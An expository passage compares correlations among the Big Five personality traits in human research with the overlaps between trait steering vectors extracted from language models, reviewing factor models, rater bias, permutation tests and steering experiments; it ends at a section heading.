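The Big Five have a reputation for independence partly because of a choice analysts make when they run a factor analysis. Factor analysis fits a few factors that reproduce the correlations among many items. The data determine the space that the factors span but not the axes within it, because turning the axes doesn't change the fit. The analyst therefore has to choose a rotation, a rule for placing the axes.

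Varimax, a popular rotation method, keeps the axes at right angles and turns them until each factor has a few large loadings (correlations with items) and many small ones. Its factors are therefore uncorrelated whatever the data look like. Oblique rotations such as oblimin allow other angles between the axes and estimate the correlations between factors.

If two traits correlate at 0.30 and every item measures one of them perfectly, the two groups of items are 73 degrees apart. Varimax sets its axes 90 degrees apart, with each group about 9 degrees inside its own axis, so each item loads 0.99 on its own factor and 0.15 on the other. An analyst who ignores loadings below 0.3 will see two independent factors. The correlation remains in the small loadings, since 2 × 0.99 × 0.15 ≈ 0.30.

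Researchers who use a questionnaire rarely work with the rotated factors. They add up the answers on each scale, and these totals correlate even when the factors were rotated to be orthogonal. One article can therefore report that the Big Five are orthogonal and another that they correlate, both from the same answers.

### The ten correlations

The standard source for the size of these correlations is a meta-analysis by van der Linden, te Nijenhuis and Bakker (2010), in *The General Factor of Personality*, which combines 212 samples with 144,117 people in total. Its estimates are:

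| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.36 |
| Agreeableness | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 1.00 |

These values are corrected for unreliability, so they estimate what the correlations would be if the scales had no random error. The calculation is similar to the split-half correction for steering directions. If both scales have a reliability of 0.75, for example, a corrected value of 0.43 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between the raw scores. The correction doesn't remove the effect of people consistently flattering themselves, because that error isn't random.

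The ten correlations have an average size of 0.31, and none is zero. Even at the largest, 0.43, one trait accounts for only 18% of the variance in the other, so many outgoing people have no interest in art.

The averages combine studies that used many different questionnaires. According to Musek's *The Overall Strength of the GFP* (2017), two-thirds of the studies used one of a few well-known families of inventories, and the rest used anything from a ten-item form to a temperament inventory. A later meta-analysis, *Meta-Analytic Five-Factor Model Personality Intercorrelations* (2020), found that the strength of the correlations depends mainly on which inventory is used and who does the rating. A single "human" matrix therefore averages over ways of measuring personality as well as over people.

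### Two factors above the five, or one

The Big Five fall into two groups, with stronger correlations within each group than between them. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (neuroticism reversed) correlate with one another at 0.41 on average, and extraversion and openness correlate at 0.43. The six correlations between the groups average only 0.25.

In 1997, Digman factor-analysed the Big Five correlations from 14 studies, five of children and adolescents and nine of adults, and found two higher-order factors in each. He provisionally called them alpha (agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability) and beta (extraversion and openness). DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins replicated the result in a university sample of 245 and a community sample of 222 in *Higher-order factors of the Big Five predict conformity* (2002). They renamed the factors Stability and Plasticity,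 and proposed serotonin as the biological basis of Stability and dopamine as the basis of Plasticity.

The two groups also correlate with each other, so they can be combined into a single higher-level factor. Musek proposed such a general factor of personality in 2007, and Rushton and Irwing soon found one in Digman's matrices too. A person who scores high on it is open-minded, hard-working, sociable, friendly and calm. Rushton and Irwing thought that evolution had favoured this combination.

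Musek's 2017 chapter compares these proposals on 21 datasets. It fits each model to the Big Five correlations and reports, among other measures, the comparative fit index (CFI). A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit, while 0 is no better than assuming that the traits are uncorrelated. Many researchers want at least 0.95. Four of the larger datasets show how the models fare:

| Dataset | One general factor | Two uncorrelated factors | Two correlated factors |
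|---|---|---|---|
| SAPA, an online survey (51,410 people) | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| MIDUS, a US national survey (4,032) | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Digman's 14 samples (4,496) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Mount and colleagues' four inventories (counted as 4,000) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Two uncorrelated factors fit all four datasets badly. One factor fits the two surveys about as well as two correlated factors do, but it fits the other two datasets much worse. Stability and Plasticity, with some correlation between them, therefore describe the matrices best overall.

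Model fit can't show whether a general factor explains the correlation between Stability and Plasticity. In Musek's results, the model with two correlated factors and the model with a general factor above them have identical fit. They must, because the general factor only re-expresses the single correlation between Stability and Plasticity as the product of two loadings. A correlation of 0.5 could come from loadings of 0.71 and 0.71, from loadings of 0.5 and 1, or from no general factor at all.

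Even the two-factor model has weak support, because it is fitted to only ten correlations and Plasticity rests on two traits. *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality*, a reanalysis of Digman's data, fitted the model to each of the 14 matrices separately. In almost all of them, the model fitted poorly or gave an improper solution, meaning impossible estimates such as a negative variance. The good fit in the table comes from pooling the samples. Pooling reduces sampling error, which could explain some of the failures, but it also hides real differences between the samples, five of which are teachers' ratings of pupils, while others are adults' ratings of themselves.

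Musek also uses a coefficient called hierarchical omega to estimate the share of variance in a total score over all five traits that comes from the general factor. The estimates range from 0.33 to 0.76 across the datasets, and the estimate for the meta-analytic matrix is 0.52. These values assume three intermediate factors. Assuming two lowers the estimate for one 50-item questionnaire from 0.40 to 0.07, so the result can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice.

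Reversing items can also inflate omega. Slides by Revelle and Wilt for the Personality Project give an example with 24 items spaced evenly around a circle. No single dimension dominates the set, and omega is 0.03. Reverse-scoring 12 of the items raises omega to 0.85, because it moves all the items into the same half of the circle, where most of them correlate positively and they no longer cancel out when summed.

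Reversing an item never changes the size of the principal components. The first two are equal in the circle, but in the Big Five matrix the first holds 45% of the variance and the second about 20%, whichever way neuroticism is scored. The first component's size does not show that it is a trait. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) complains that psychologists too often treat hierarchies of this kind as real things without asking what use they are.

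### One rater or several

The obvious alternative to a general factor is that people who like themselves give themselves good marks across the board. Psychologists call this halo. Suppose the five traits are unrelated, each with a variance of 1, and each rater adds the same bonus h to every desirable trait. Two traits rated by the same person then correlate at

var(h) / (1 + var(h))

A bonus with a variance of 0.43 gives every pair of traits a correlation of 0.30, close to the average in the meta-analysis, even if the traits themselves are unrelated. The same arithmetic applies to the shared step s in the trait directions.

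Asking several people about the same person helps separate real correlations between traits from those caused by people rating themselves favorably. A person's favorable view of themselves doesn't affect how their mother rates them, so it can't inflate the correlation between self-rated extraversion and mother-rated openness. Disagreement between raters also lowers that correlation, so it needs to be corrected for. If two raters' scores for the same trait correlate at 0.5, and their scores for different traits correlate at 0.1, the estimated correlation between the traits themselves is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2.

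In 2004, Biesanz and West published the result that critics of higher-order factors cite most. They compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by their peers and parents. The Big Five were correlated within a single kind of rater, but the correlations were close to zero in the variance that different kinds of rater shared. On this evidence, the traits are orthogonal and the correlations in questionnaires come from the raters.

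DeYoung reached a different answer in 2006 with 490 people, each rated by four informants. The Big Five still correlated in the variance that all four informants shared, and formed Stability and Plasticity. DeYoung attributed some of the difference to the questionnaire. Biesanz and West had used 97 single adjectives. In DeYoung's data, raters agreed less about single adjectives than about short phrases, and the traits correlated less when the ratings used adjectives. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because a model of the shared variance already allows for ordinary disagreement. Low agreement would make the estimated correlations less precise, but it wouldn't by itself push them towards zero.

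Chang, Connelly and Geeza's 2012 meta-analysis combined the multi-rater studies. After they removed the effects specific to each kind of rater, the correlations were modest but not zero. Their test did not support the general factor, while Stability and Plasticity fitted acceptably. However, Stability was hard to tell apart from emotional stability, and Plasticity from extraversion, so it is unclear whether the two factors add anything to the existing traits.

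Anusic and colleagues tried to accommodate both sides in 2009 with a model that includes a halo factor, which raises all the desirable traits together, plus alpha and beta factors for the correlations that remain. They linked halo to self-enhancement, the habit of seeing oneself more favorably than others do. One of them called the model a compromise in a 2019 post on the Replication Index blog, *When Personality Psychologists Are High*. He recalled that DeYoung had reviewed the paper and that the higher-order factors were difficult to identify. According to a second post on the blog, researchers who test Stability usually fit only the model they prefer, as in a study that linked Stability to a marker of serotonin function.

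Multi-rater analyses can miss some bias and discard some real information. Friends and parents talk to one another, so a good reputation can produce a halo that several raters share, which the analysis would not remove. Treating everything that only one rater sees as bias also loses some of what people know about themselves, such as worries they never mention to their friends.

Defenders of higher-order factors also point to what the factors predict. In the 2010 study, van der Linden and colleagues found that a general factor score was related to supervisors' ratings of job performance, which can't be inflated by employees rating themselves too favourably. DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins found that people higher in Stability tended to conform more, while those higher in Plasticity tended to conform less. In a dissertation comparing higher-order factors with the Big Five, Wilmot found that Stability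 was the strongest predictor of counterproductive behaviour and Plasticity the strongest predictor of leadership.

These results make it hard to believe that the scores contain only self-flattery, but they are weaker evidence for a common cause. A general factor score includes conscientiousness, which should predict job performance on its own. Averaging several useful predictors also generally improves on each of them. If three traits correlate at 0.41 and each predicts an outcome equally well, their average will predict it about 28% better than any one of them, whether or not Stability exists as a common cause.

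### Scales that mix two traits

Ashton, Lee and colleagues argued for a third explanation in *Higher-order factors of personality* (2009): scales can correlate because they contain blends of orthogonal factors, even without a higher-order trait or biased raters. Warmth, for instance, is partly extraversion and partly agreeableness. If the scale for either trait includes questions about warmth, it will also partly measure the other trait.

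As with the spillover in BIG5-CHAT's texts, a small overlap between scales is enough to make their scores correlate. If each of two scales measures its own factor plus 0.2 units of the other, the scores correlate at 0.38 even though the factors are unrelated. The varimax example shows why Big Five totals can't reveal whether the factors themselves are correlated. Two correlated factors whose items each measure only one factor produce the same correlations as two orthogonal factors whose items all load 0.99 on one factor and 0.15 on the other.

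Correlations between narrower traits, called facets, can help distinguish the explanations. Replication Index's *Testing Hierarchical Models of Personality with Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2019) predicts that if Plasticity causes both extraversion and openness, most facets of extraversion should correlate with most facets of openness. For example, assertiveness should correlate with an interest in art, and sociability with curiosity. If blends are responsible, a few mixed facets should account for nearly all of the correlation. The post also criticizes earlier tests of higher-order models for relying on Big Five items or scales, because the results then depend on which items were picked.

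Ashton and colleagues compared a model with blends to a model with higher-order factors in three samples, using a questionnaire that splits each Big Five trait into two aspects. The model with blends fitted better. In a second questionnaire, they found sets of items for six personality factors that were uncorrelated with one another, so nearly orthogonal scales are possible if researchers select items for this. The selected items may no longer cover what people ordinarily mean by each trait, however, since dropping warmth makes extraversion narrower.

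Item wording can also make scales correlate. In *Five-Factor Personality Inventories Have a Competence-Related Higher-Order Factor Due to Item Phrasing*, Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020) noticed that many items describe how well a person does something instead of what the person does. Both experts and laypeople could identify these items. Answers to them produced a higher-order factor, and a single general factor described the competence part of the answers better than separate links to each of the Big Five. "I make a mess of things" seems to be such an item. Someone who feels generally capable will disagree with it, and also with statements about being bad with people or slow to understand ideas.

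Each of the three explanations probably accounts for some of the correlations in the table. The multi-rater results suggest that much of the 0.31 average comes from the rater. Blends are a likely source of the correlation that remains across raters, because friends will agree that someone is warm, and warmth will then count towards two traits in all of their ratings. The smaller correlation left over may belong to the traits themselves, but nobody has a firm figure for it.

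### What people believe goes together

People also have beliefs about which traits go together, which psychologists call an implicit personality theory. Most of us would guess that a tidy person is punctual, and perhaps that a cheerful one is kind. These beliefs can be wrong, so the correlations people expect between traits may differ from the actual ones.

Correlations between people's traits are easily confused with raters' beliefs about which traits go together, because those beliefs affect the ratings. Someone asked whether a colleague is imaginative may never have seen them do anything imaginative, and will guess from what they do know about them. Passini and Norman tested this in 1966 by having students rate classmates they had just met. The ratings yielded much the same five factors as ratings by people who knew one another well. The students can hardly have learned those factors by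 watching each other, so most of the structure must have come from beliefs they already held.

Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, compared ratings of real people with direct judgements of how trait concepts are related. They used seven datasets and 57 scales, each running between two opposite terms. Variants of the Big Five appeared in all seven datasets, and the three largest factors were very similar throughout. These three could be re-expressed as one dimension of general evaluation, running from good to bad, and two descriptive dimensions. The judgements of trait concepts had a simpler structure than the ratings of people, as one would expect if beliefs about personality depend heavily on whether a trait is good or bad.

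People's beliefs about which traits go together, called implicit personality theories, may be roughly accurate because people form them partly by watching others. If conscientious people really are somewhat calmer, for example, a belief that pairs the two traits will be roughly right. These beliefs may still exaggerate, since people can turn a weak tendency among acquaintances into a firm expectation about strangers. Researchers who separate one rater's bias from what raters have in common find that the bias tends to follow people's ideas of which traits belong together, so the halo in a questionnaire may come partly from implicit personality theories.

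In written text, writers' beliefs about which traits go together may matter more than how the traits correlate in people. A novelist who makes a character careless can choose whether the character is also anxious, unconstrained by any real person's scores. Writers of recommendation letters, horoscopes and jokes about accountants also combine traits because the combination seems natural to them, or occasionally because it is surprising. In a diary or Facebook post, by contrast, the writer's own personality affects the text, even if the writer has no theory about personality. Language models train on both kinds of text, and the trait associations in either kind need not match the questionnaire correlations in the table.

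## Comparing the model's overlaps with human correlations

The overlaps between the trait directions that Bhandari and colleagues extracted have the same signs as the Big Five correlations in people, but their sizes follow the human pattern only loosely. A larger comparison of 385 traits found a close match with how people rate fictional characters. It is still unclear what causes either resemblance. It could be how traits go together in people, what people believe about those traits, or how developers make the models and the texts.

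### The ten pairs side by side

The table reverses neuroticism into emotional stability, so a positive value always means that the desirable ends of two traits go together. The human correlations come from the 2010 meta-analysis by van der Linden and colleagues. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) also gives a range for each pair, which should contain the true correlation in 80% of the settings where researchers might measure it.

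| Pair | Cosine in the model | Correlation in people | Human 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, extraversion | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.57 |
| Agreeableness, stability | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.55 |
| Openness, stability | 0.48 | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.36 |
| Extraversion, stability | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness, stability | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.69 |
| Openness, agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
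| Openness, conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.06 to 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.26 to 0.61 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.52 |

All ten cosines have the same sign as the corresponding human correlations. This is weaker evidence than ten independent matches would be, because a single shared component could produce all ten. If every direction partly encodes how desirable a trait is, that shared component raises every cosine.

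The ranking of the trait pairs agrees less well. Openness and extraversion have the largest cosine in the model and tie with conscientiousness and agreeableness for the largest correlation in people. But conscientiousness and agreeableness rank near the bottom in the model, while openness and stability rank third in the model and last in people. Conscientiousness and extraversion are almost orthogonal in the model but correlate at 0.29 in people.

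### Why the sizes are hard to compare

The cosines average 0.39 and the human correlations 0.31, but the closeness of these averages means very little. The correlations are calculated across people and the cosines across coordinates inside a model, so there is no reason to expect a correlation of 0.3 to correspond to a cosine of 0.3.

Extending the earlier two-trait model to five traits shows how much the cosines between directions can differ from human correlations. If a language model encodes all five traits along perpendicular directions, and the traits in the texts correlate exactly as they do in people, directions estimated from mean differences would have cosines between 0.47 and 0.78, with an average of 0.64. Regression with very little noise would give cosines of zero on the same texts. Human correlations averaging 0.31 are therefore compatible with a wide range of average cosines,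 depending on the estimator.

The correlations between traits in humans also depend on how they are measured and calculated. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports an average correlation of 0.33 on a 44-item questionnaire and only 0.10 on a 10-item one. The meta-analytic average is 0.225 before correction for unreliability and 0.31 after it. Park, Wiernik and colleagues traced much of this variation to the inventory in their 2020 meta-analysis, and they offer a framework for choosing the human correlation matrix that suits a given study, which anyone comparing models with people also has to do.

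The pattern across trait pairs is safer to compare than the size of the overlaps. In the five-trait calculation, using mean differences roughly doubles every value but keeps the pairs in the same order as in humans. The short Chinese questionnaire shrinks the correlations but keeps the same general pattern. The pattern also depends on the method, however. Low-noise regression would erase it entirely, and Frising and Balcells's directions have so little cross-talk that they leave little pattern to compare with people.

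### Testing the match with 120 relabellings

Across the ten trait pairs, the correlation between the model's overlaps and the human correlations is 0.92 with neuroticism scored the usual way. With neuroticism reversed, it is 0.32, and the rank correlation is 0.25.

The higher figure, 0.92, comes almost entirely from the signs. In that comparison, both lists have negative values for the four pairs that involve neuroticism and positive values for the other six, which is enough to make the lists correlate. Shuffling the names of the other four human traits, for example putting agreeableness in place of openness, always leaves the correlation between 0.84 and 0.96. The figure is therefore almost no evidence that the same traits overlap in the model as in people.

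The reversed version is more informative, and its match of 0.32 with the meta-analysis is weak. After the same reversal, the 44-item correlations from the Chinese-language study, which come from a single sample of people, match the meta-analysis at 0.86.

The ten cosines come from only five directions, and each direction enters four of them, so they are not independent, as an ordinary significance test would assume. The usual remedy is a permutation test, which relabels whole traits and counts how often a wrong labelling matches the human correlations at least as well as the right one. Five traits allow only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 labellings, including the correct one, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/120, or about 0.008, however good the match.

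The limit hardly matters here. With neuroticism reversed, 24 of the 120 labellings match the human correlations at least as well as the correct one does, so p = 0.20. Scoring neuroticism the usual way lowers this to 7 in 120, or 0.06, because only labellings that leave neuroticism in its place can match as well. Neither result is strong evidence that the model reproduces the human pattern beyond the signs of the correlations.

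The PERSONA vectors match human correlations less closely on the pairs that Feng and colleagues report. Stability and conscientiousness overlap strongly in both the vectors and people. But the "outgoing" vector has a cosine of 0.64 with the "careless" vector, whereas extraverted people tend to be slightly more conscientious than average. The "outgoing" and "calm" vectors have a cosine of at most 0.09, although extraversion and stability correlate at 0.36 in people. If language models had simply learned the human correlations, the two methods should at least agree on the signs.

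### A general axis and a second one

Personality psychologists would look in these cosines for a general factor and for the split between Stability and Plasticity. The eigenvalues of the cosine matrix give a rough indication of both. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the five directions' squared projections onto one of five perpendicular axes. The eigenvalues for the printed cosines are about 2.60, 1.07, 0.67, 0.42 and 0.23, so the first axis accounts for 52% of the total and the second for 21%, compared with 45% and 20% in people.

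The loadings below are the cosines between each trait's direction and the axis. For people, they are the corresponding correlations.

| | Model, first axis | People, first axis | Model, second axis | People, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.54 | 0.72 | −0.65 | −0.36 |
| Agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.68 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
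| Emotional stability | 0.82 | 0.71 | −0.15 | −0.29 |

The model's shares differ from the principal component shares that Bhandari and colleagues report, because their analysis appears to centre the vectors first.

The first axis looks like the general factor of personality, since all five traits load on it in the desirable direction. On the second, extraversion and openness load in the opposite direction from conscientiousness, agreeableness and, weakly, emotional stability, which is the division between the higher-order factors Plasticity and Stability.

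Much of the first resemblance is automatic, however, because the general axis follows from the ten positive cosines, so the two count as one finding. When every entry of such a matrix is positive, the first axis must have the same sign on all five traits. Its eigenvalue also mostly reflects the average cosine, since an average of 0.39 guarantees a first eigenvalue of at least 2.56.

The second axis adds some information. It must be perpendicular to the first, so it has to set some traits against others, but it need not match the human division. Of the ten ways to split five traits into a pair and a trio, the human division (openness and extraversion against the rest) has the highest average cosine within groups, at 0.495. Pairing conscientiousness and agreeableness instead gives 0.488, so a change of 0.03 in one cosine could reverse the order.

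Openness has the weakest link to the first axis in people but one of the strongest in the model. The model's second axis mainly contrasts extraversion with conscientiousness, whereas openness has the largest loading on the second axis in people.

Human samples also vary considerably in these details. In *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, a longitudinal twin study, extraversion and openness load most strongly on the general factor (0.71 and 0.65) and agreeableness loads only weakly (0.25). *The Overall Strength of the GFP* reports the variance explained by the first component as a share of the variance explained by the first two, for 21 datasets. That share ranges from 0.61 to 0.82, and the model's 0.71 is near the middle.

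The human correlation matrix supports the three-level structure. *The General Factor of Personality as Ego-Resiliency* (Dunkel, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) added a measure of resilience to that matrix and compared two models. A general factor above Stability and Plasticity had a comparative fit index of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for a general factor linked directly to the five traits. A similar test on the cosines would mean little, because fit statistics require a sample size and there isn't one for five directions in a single language model.

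One matrix from one unnamed model can show that a human-like arrangement is possible, but not that it is typical. Bhandari and colleagues extracted directions from five models, so they could easily strengthen the evidence by publishing the other four matrices. Matrices from different texts would strengthen it more, because all five models were given dialogues from the same dataset.

### 385 traits and the ratings of fictional characters

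*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (September 2026) avoids the shortage of traits by comparing hundreds at once. Its human data come from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters from 1 to 100 between two opposite words, such as "cowardly" and "brave". The quiz has collected 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 characters on 499 of these scales.

Geng and colleagues, who ran the study, dropped scales about matters such as age, occupation and hair colour, and scales on which too few characters scored near either end. This left 414 scales and 2,000 characters, with a median of 26 ratings for each character on each scale. They then correlated the average ratings across characters for every pair of scales. The resulting matrix shows which traits people see as going together. It is extremely reliable, since matrices from two random halves of the raters correlate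 at 0.998. However, it describes impressions of characters, not the personalities of living people.

The model's overlaps come only from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A second model wrote ten everyday scenarios for each scale in which people at opposite ends would act differently. Qwen then described what it would do in each scenario while playing a named character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning". Five characters, ten scenarios and three attempts gave 150 answers for each end of a scale. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and only clear examples were kept. Four people checked 100 answers and agreed with the intended end for 79% of those the judge would keep.

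For each of the 385 scales with enough good answers, Geng and colleagues averaged the layer-20 activations over each response and subtracted the average for one end of the scale from the average for the other. They then correlated these vectors with one another, and the resulting 73,920 values correlate at 0.765 with the human ones. In 10,000 random relabellings of the traits, this correlation had a standard deviation of only 0.0037, so chance is very unlikely to explain the match. With 385 traits, the number of possible relabellings no longer limits the test.

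The match also holds for most individual traits. The median correlation between a trait's human row and its model row is 0.80. Agreement is highest for scales like "bitter" to "sweet" and lowest for scales like "Coke" to "Pepsi", where the correct answer is unclear.

The two main axes hold 59% of the variance. The larger, with 37%, separates traits such as "knowledgeable" and "diligent" from "ignorant" and "lazy". The other, with 22%, separates traits such as "warm" and "joyful" from "cold" and "miserable". Psychologists call these axes competence and warmth. But it takes 21 components to reach 90% of the variance, so the vectors don't lie in a plane.

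Several controls make the result more convincing:

| Control | Correlation with the human map |
|---|---|
| All 385 traits | 0.765 |
| Without pairs from the same cluster of near-synonyms | 0.708 |
| Without the average of all the vectors | 0.764 |
| Without the first principal component | 0.614 |
| 220 traits, instruction names character and trait | 0.775 |
| Same 220 traits, instruction names only the character | 0.707 |
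| Same 220 traits, instruction names only the trait | 0.635 |

The last three rows matter most because the characters can introduce human correlations into the vectors. Geng and colleagues chose the characters from the same ratings that produced the human map. If the characters whom people rate as most cunning are also cold and ambitious, the answers for "cunning" will contain coldness and ambition, even if the model represents the three traits separately. This is the same spillover problem as in BIG5-CHAT. The instructions that name only the trait avoid it, so 0.635 is probably the fairer estimate, and it is still a substantial match.

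Removing the average vector is a weak control for a shared good-to-bad component. The order of the two words on a scale is arbitrary, so this component would point forwards on some scales and backwards on others, and would mostly cancel in the average. Matching signs alone lifted the Big Five comparison from 0.32 to 0.92, and a model that represented only which words are compliments would get many of the signs right here too. The public data could be used to repeat the comparison with the desirable word second on every scale, which would show how much of the 0.765 depends on the good-to-bad distinction.

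Geng and colleagues also projected quoted dialogue from 256 other characters onto the vectors. The resulting profiles correlated with people's ratings at a median of 0.33 across all the traits, and the correlation was positive for 95% of the characters. One mismatch was Aladdin, whose clever dialogue scored as studious and disciplined, although people rate him as a spontaneous goof-off. The vectors seem to measure how a character speaks, which can differ from the character's personality.

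### What could produce the resemblance

At least five hypotheses could explain why the model's personality directions overlap in a pattern somewhat like the correlations between human traits. They can all be partly true, so it is useful to ask what each predicts that the others do not.

Text may reflect real correlations between people's traits. If outgoing people tend to be imaginative, their posts will show both traits, and a model trained on the posts will learn the two together. The Facebook users behind BIG5-CHAT have scores on all five traits, so researchers could test this by choosing posts so that the writers' trait scores are uncorrelated, retraining the text generators and computing the directions again. If real correlations are the cause, the overlaps should shrink towards zero. The existing numbers are some evidence against this explanation on its own. In the five-trait calculation,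 human correlations in the texts give a cosine of 0.63 between conscientiousness and extraversion, but the published value is 0.04. Different layer weights for the two traits could have lowered the cosine, but probably not by this much unless the traits depend on largely separate layers.

The September study best fits the explanation that the overlaps come from people's beliefs about traits, since its human map consists of impressions. Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is latent in language. Beliefs and real covariation lead to similar predictions wherever the beliefs are accurate, so a test has to use traits on which they disagree. It would compare the model's directions with correlations that remain when several people rate the same person, and with correlations from ratings of strangers or direct judgements of which words go together. If beliefs are responsible, the directions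 should follow the second set where the two conflict. The September study compared the model only with impressions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

A simpler possibility is general approval or disapproval. The model may represent every desirable trait partly as "good", with no idea of which desirable traits accompany which. This predicts a very regular matrix. If gᵢ is the cosine between trait i's direction and the shared "good" direction, and the directions have nothing else in common, then

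cos(i, j) = gᵢ gⱼ

If approval alone explained the matrix, multiplying the cosines for openness–extraversion and conscientiousness–agreeableness would give the same result as multiplying those for openness–conscientiousness and extraversion–agreeableness, because both products contain the same four values of g. The actual products are 0.23 and 0.08, so approval alone can't explain the matrix, although it could easily explain why all ten cosines are positive.

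The human correlations fail the same test, with 0.18 and 0.05, so general approval alone can't explain them either. To measure how much of the model's overlap comes from approval, researchers could use pairs of words that describe similar behaviour, one approving and one disapproving, such as "bold" and "reckless" or "thrifty" and "stingy". The difference between the approving and disapproving words gives a direction that represents approval and little else. If approval is the main cause, removing that direction from the five trait vectors should remove most of the overlap. If beliefs about particular traits are the cause, openness and extraversion should still overlap.

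The pattern of overlaps may also come from the language model that wrote the texts. Llama models generated the BIG5-CHAT replies, and their own associations between traits could have influenced every high and low example. To test this, several model families could each generate a set of labelled texts, and each family could then process all the sets. If the generating model is responsible for the pattern, the cosines should change with the model that generated the texts and stay much the same across the models that process them.

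The principal component shares are similar for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models reading the same dialogues, which hints that the overlaps come from the dialogues. But these models probably also learned from much of the same web text, so they could share associations from their training. Adding human-written texts labeled for all five traits to the experiment would help, because a pattern that appears only in generated text can't come directly from human writers.

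Finally, developers train chat models to be helpful, careful, calm and friendly assistants. The desirable ends of the five traits may overlap because they all fit this character and the undesirable ends all conflict with it. A description of someone high on the human general factor would also describe fairly well what developers want from a chatbot. Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues found that this factor correlates at 0.85 with self-rated emotional intelligence, but only at 0.28 with tests of emotional ability.

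The September study shows that this training can affect the extraction of trait vectors. On 54 scales with one harmful end, Qwen gave too few usable answers for that end on 18 scales when the instruction named only the trait, but enough on all 54 when it also named a character. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment training. The model's overlaps matched human correlations more closely with the characters, where the assistant's manners interfere less. If those manners created the match, one would expect the opposite, though spillover from the characters themselves makes the comparison less clean.

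Testing a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant, would give a clearer answer. If assistant training causes the overlap, the cosines should be much smaller in the base model than in its chat version when both read the same texts. Under the other four explanations, most of the overlap should already be present in the base model. Bhandari and colleagues' method suits this test because the model only has to read finished dialogues, not follow instructions.

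## Steering one trait and changing others, before and after removing the overlap

In published experiments, steering one trait changes the others by anything from almost nothing to as much as the intended trait, and the cosines between the trait vectors predict these changes poorly. PERSONA's "nervous" vector has a cosine of 0.60 with "careless" but makes the text only slightly more careless. In a 2026 experiment by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, vectors with cosines of zero change the other traits nearly as much as overlapping vectors do.

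### PERSONA's two-trait experiment

Feng and colleagues held the strength (α) of the "outgoing" vector at 1 in Qwen2.5-7B and varied the strength of the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. They ran every combination three times at each of five neighbouring layers, and a judge model scored both traits from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores for layer 20. Its last column comes from their separate test of the "compassionate" vector alone.

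| Strength of "compassionate" | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Agreeableness without "outgoing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 71.8 |
| 0 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 85.6 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 98.4 | 97.1 |

Each unit of steering along the "compassionate" vector, for coefficients between −1 and 1, raised agreeableness by 5.3 points on average across the five layers, while extraversion rose by about 0.6. Feng and colleagues take this ratio of nearly nine to one as evidence that the vectors are causally independent.

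The experiment is a fairly easy test of independence because it covers only one pair of traits, and that pair has one of the smallest cosines in the BIG5-CHAT matrix (0.25). Extraversion stayed between 79 and 86 at every layer, so we can't tell from the scores how "compassionate" would affect text that isn't already outgoing. Agreeableness started at 91 and had little room to rise. From α = 1 to α = 2 it gained only 2.2 points, while extraversion gained 0.5, about a quarter as much.

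The last column also suggests that the two vectors interact. Subtracting "compassionate" lowers agreeableness by 19 points on its own, but by only 5.7 when "outgoing" is added. If the two tests used the same questions, adding "outgoing" kept agreeableness 13.5 points higher. The effect doesn't appear in the other three rows, where agreeableness is near the top of the scale with or without "outgoing".

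Feng and colleagues also tested two vectors that overlap, "nervous" and "careless", which have a cosine of 0.60. Adding "nervous" at double strength raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18% of the main effect. This is much less than one would expect from the cosine. If the two vectors are about equally long, adding two units of "nervous" also moves the activation 1.2 units along "careless", and one unit of "careless" by itself raises carelessness to 83.8. The "nervous" vector may be shorter, but it would have to be much shorter to explain the gap.

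The best evidence for independence in this experiment comes from the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors. Adding "nervous" left inventiveness at 63.1, compared with 63.3 for the unsteered model, even though a score in the middle of the scale had room to rise or fall. Adding both vectors gave 87.9 for inventiveness and 44.8 for nervousness, almost the same as adding each alone. Carelessness rose to 11.2, exactly the starting score plus the side effects of each vector alone.

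### Side effects in 13 models

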